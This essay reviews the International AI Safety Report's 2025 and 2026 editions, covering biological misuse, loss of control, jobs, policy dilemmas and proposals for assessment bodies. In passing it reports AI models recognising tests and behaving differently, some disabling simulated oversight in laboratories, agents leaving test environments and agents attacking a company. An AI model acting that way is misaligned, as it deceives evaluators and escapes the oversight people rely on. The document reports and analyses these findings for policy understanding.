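Many governments have backed an effort to give all sides of these disputes the same account of the evidence. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them.

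### How the experts write it

The British government commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute provides operational support, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 people write the text under Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it. Specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers use the comments they find appropriate, and no government or company can block a sentence.

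Developers take part mainly as reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. The 2025 list of reviewers includes Z.ai, under its other name, Zhipu, but not OpenAI. Neither xAI nor Nvidia is on either list. A company can review a draft without accepting it, but reviewing gives it a chance to point out mistakes, which makes it harder to complain later that the report misdescribed the evidence.

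The International AI Safety Report describes policy options without recommending any. Bengio and colleagues explain, for example, that companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop would-be attackers, and that users can easily strip the safeguards from open-weight models. They do not say whether governments should require the screening or restrict the models. This is close to Jeffrey's view that scientists should report the evidence and leave the decision to others. Leaving out recommendations also lets countries with opposed policies support the same text. But developers will not find guidance in the report on how much evidence should trigger a delay.

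### What a year of research settled

Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, covered many of the same topics as the 2026 edition. The table compares three of them.

| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Graders preferred a model's weapon plans to those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time. One company raised its risk rating from low to medium. | A model outperforms 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Several companies have added safeguards because they cannot rule out helping novices. | Whether materials, equipment and practical skill still stop most attackers |
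| Loss of control | Researchers have seen modest progress towards the abilities an AI would need. | Models regularly recognise tests, and some have disabled simulated oversight in laboratories. | Whether AI will gain the necessary abilities and use them |
| Jobs | Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2%. | Studies in Denmark and the United States find no effect on total employment. Others find fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations. | Whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people |

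Evidence about what models know about biology became firmer, but evidence about what people can do with them improved much less. In 2025 the International AI Safety Report noted that nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work under a model's guidance. A year later, the next edition cited one uplift trial that found substantial help with planning and older trials that had found little or none, and it called for larger studies. Active Site's laboratory trial, whose main result was inconclusive, came out the same month as that edition, too late to be included because the edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Experts still disagreed about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or gives novices new abilities.

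In the 2026 report's discussion of biology, Bengio and colleagues write that companies could not exclude the possibility that their models might help novices. This describes the companies' standard of proof, not the size of the danger. A worried reader can take the sentence as a warning and a sceptic can take it as an admission that nobody has found definitive evidence, and both would be reading it accurately.

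Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. Researchers gained more examples of relevant behaviour in 2025 but didn't get much closer to agreement. The 2025 edition describes three camps of experts, who thought loss of control implausible, likely, or fairly improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition describes two, who consider it either implausible or likely enough to deserve attention. This change doesn't necessarily mean that any experts changed their minds. Both editions describe loss of control as a risk "whose likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous".

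Neither edition gives the share of experts in each camp or the probabilities they assign to loss of control. Someone who put the chance at 1% could call it implausible or say that 1% is enough to deserve attention. The wording therefore mixes a disagreement about how likely loss of control is with one about how likely it must be to deserve attention. The organisers of the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts asked for numbers, which revealed a gap between 0.12% and 20% that phrases like these would hide.

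The 2026 report does explain the dispute better. In 2025 Bengio attributed it partly to the difficulty of extrapolating from the available evidence. The 2026 report traces it to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. This explanation is more useful for narrowing the dispute, because researchers can test how models behave and developers can decide which systems their models are allowed to access.

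Evidence about AI's current effects on jobs became firmer. The Danish and American studies found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in overall employment. Several other studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or risen. These results are compatible because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of total employment.

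Economists still disagree about whether AI's effects on work will be modest or whether wages and employment could fall sharply. Bengio and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A finding that total employment has not changed so far is weak evidence on either question, because both concern systems much more capable than those in use in 2025.

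### Acting early or acting late

Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, which arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt rules that do not work and are hard to remove, while one that waits for strong evidence may leave people exposed to harm or find that it can no longer prevent it.

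Whether waiting makes sense depends on whether the evidence will arrive before the harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, that it would cause a loss of 100, and that a precaution costing 2 would remove it. Acting now costs 2. Suppose also that a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real. If it is not, waiting saves the whole cost of the precaution. If it is, there is a probability *h* that disaster strikes before the research is finished. The expected cost of waiting is then

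0.05 × [100*h* + 2(1 − *h*)] = 0.1 + 4.9*h*,

which is below 2 when *h* is less than about 39%.

People who accept the 5% can therefore still disagree about *h*, and about whether the research would settle anything. The three topics differ in both respects. Effects on employment will probably build up over years, and statistical offices will record them, so a government can often wait and then help the workers who lost out. It might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic or a loss of control. And if the first clear evidence of a danger would be the disaster itself, a government that waits for that evidence will take precautions too late.

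Companies and governments have tried to escape the dilemma by deciding in advance what would make them act. Bengio describes one approach in which new evidence of risk triggers specific safeguards, and another in which a developer must supply evidence of safety before releasing a model. When evidence is thin, the first approach allows a release that the second would block. Zuckerberg's promise to adjust if harmful examples emerge is a loose version of the first. Anthropic's decision to keep extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 until it could show that the model was safe enough without them is closer to the second.

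### Whether the report changed anyone's position

The report's influence on developers is hard to trace because it summarises studies they could already read and had often carried out themselves. On biology, most of the influence went from the companies to the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safeguards in 2025 after their own tests, and the 2026 edition records this.

The clearest changes of position in 2026 had causes other than the report. Altman cited the Hugging Face intrusion, and Amodei cited the intrusion and the speed at which AI was improving itself. Both developments came after the 2026 edition. In August, six months after that edition, Zuckerberg argued for wide release. Meta had reviewed the edition, in which Bengio and colleagues warn that nobody can recall an open-weight model. Zuckerberg may still have taken it into account, because they also list the benefits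 of open-weight models and write that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. He and Amodei could therefore both quote the report accurately in support of their positions.

The report may have more influence through governments, its intended readers, but it lost an important supporter when the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed on its release. The 2025 panel had included a nominee from the US Department of Commerce. The other 29 countries on that panel, including China, all appear again in 2026.

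Politics explains this better than the evidence does. Donald Trump became president as the first edition came out. At the Paris summit a few weeks later, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts this with the 2023 summit, where Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full spectrum of AI risk. Between the two summits, the evidence for several of those risks had grown stronger.

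Researchers at Stanford, MIT and other American universities still helped write the 2026 edition, so the refusal probably did little harm to the report's quality. It may have done more to limit the report's use, because most of the leading Western developers are American and the government with the most power over them no longer has a nominee on the panel. A country's support can also become a signal of its politics, and people may then judge the findings by who endorsed them.

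### What climate science achieved, and how slowly

The best-known model for such an assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. One of its main estimates is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979, a group of American scientists put the figure between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, but in 2013 its likely range was again 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021, 42 years after the American estimate, the IPCC narrowed the range to between 2.5 and 4°C, half its original width.

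Scientists agreed about the cause long before that. The IPCC reported in 1995 that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate, and in 2007 that human emissions had very likely caused most of the recent warming. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, while the range was still as wide as in 1979. So an assessment can be useful without settling how large a danger is. For AI, the equivalent might be agreement that certain kinds of training make models more likely to deceive people, even if experts still disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe.

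Decades of climate assessments have not settled who should pay for climate change. People who accept every IPCC finding still disagree about how much the present generation owes to later ones, and whether countries that industrialised early should bear more of the cost. Better estimates of warming change the estimated cost, but they can't show how to divide it fairly.

Daniel Sarewitz went further in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), arguing that more science can prolong a dispute about values. He says nature is complicated enough that each side can find sound facts to support what it already wants. Different disciplines also study different parts of a problem. In arguments over genetically modified crops, ecologists and molecular biologists tend to notice different things, and their findings suit different values. More research then gives both sides more material,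 while politicians can put off a decision by asking for another study. Sarewitz concludes that people should first state their values openly and settle the conflict over them politically, and only then use science to work out how to reach the goals they have chosen.

People on each side can already choose evidence about AI that supports their view. Someone who opposes restrictions can cite the main result of Active Site's laboratory trial, and someone who favours them can cite Anthropic's planning trial. Both trials are real evidence, and a third could easily give each side more to cite.

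But Sarewitz's argument applies best to disputes that are mainly about values, and much of the dispute over AI is not. In the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, few of the root disagreements about existential risk were value judgements. Settling values first, as Sarewitz proposes, is also hard because people often can't tell which of their values are at stake until they know the likely consequences. Altman accepts limited harm in return for freedom but rejects any risk of catastrophe. Even with those values settled, he would still need evidence to know which of them applies to a particular model. An assessment can also reduce selective quotation by explaining why two trials differ, for instance because one tested planning and the other practical work.

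### Where the comparison with climate fails

The AI systems that an assessment covers can be out of date before it appears, whereas climate scientists have had decades to study one planet whose physics does not change. The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach.

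The report's writers added shorter updates between the annual editions. When the first came out, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could not keep up with advances in AI. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

The 2026 edition became outdated just as quickly. It describes agents as reliably completing some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview completing tasks that take a person just over three hours, at 80% reliability. The edition also describes agents as failing at longer tasks and losing track of their progress. Five months after it came out, OpenAI's agents attacked another company over a weekend. In July the edition was still a good guide to the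 research methods, but it no longer described the abilities of the newest models well.

The other large difference is access to data. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without relying on oil companies, but AI developers hold much of the evidence about their own systems, including training data, internal test results and safety problems that arose during development. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies use internal models more capable than any available to the public, and that outsiders cannot afford to repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even when outside evaluators are given access, companies can withhold some of the evaluators' findings. Some AI models also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem that does not arise when measuring the atmosphere.

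### Proposals for a better instrument

One modest proposal is to agree on what to research before trying to agree on the conclusions. The Singapore Consensus, which researchers from several countries first drew up in 2025, lists priorities for AI safety research under three headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. Rival companies can support such a list more easily than a conclusion about risk, because better tests help all of them without committing any of them to a policy. For the same reason, support for the list does not show how large anyone thinks the danger is.

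Bommasani, who was also one of the International AI Safety Report's writers, wants something more ambitious. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. He thinks the report synthesises evidence very well and should keep to that, since producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. When he wrote, he knew of no established body that formed such a consensus for AI policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, take on this role.

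He would borrow several methods from the IPCC. Its authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. They express remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, so that "likely", for example, means at least 66%. They can also describe alternative interpretations and record dissent. Applied to loss of control, these methods would replace phrases such as "some experts" with probability ranges and the reasons for each. Readers could then see whether a new finding had narrowed the ranges.

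NeurIPS has weaknesses for this role. Bommasani acknowledges that it depends heavily on AI industry money and that industry figures are prominent among its attendees and leaders. He thinks its existing conflict-of-interest rules for reviewing papers could manage this. That seems optimistic, because a conclusion about regulation could affect the income of the companies that fund the conference, which a single paper seldom does. AI researchers also have no special expertise in virology or labour economics, so the conference would have to bring in other specialists for two of the three topics in the table.

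The United Nations has since set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including economics, human rights and child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel's members come from all five UN regions. It plans short briefs on fast-moving issues, and its next annual report is due to inform a second dialogue in May 2027.

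The panel's wider membership should make it more credible to countries that have no frontier developer. But its findings are not fully independent of the earlier report's, because Bengio led that report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. If the two assessments agree, the second adds less evidence than it would if someone else had led it. The chairs' statements may also put off sceptics. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Ressa says the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". That is as much a political judgement as a scientific finding, and an executive at Meta or Nvidia would probably reject it.

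The panel has also faced questions about money. Ahmed (2026) reported in September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties give critics a reason to dismiss findings they dislike, though they do not show that any finding is wrong. Full disclosure in advance would have weakened the critics' objection. The panel also needs governments' trust at a time when the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are moving apart, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates.

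Neither a conference nor a UN panel can compel a company to hand over its records. An assessment body could partly get round this by asking the evaluators already working inside several companies the same questions, such as how many agents each company has launched and how many of those have left their test environments. If the companies let the evaluators answer, the body could publish the combined answers without revealing any one company's methods.
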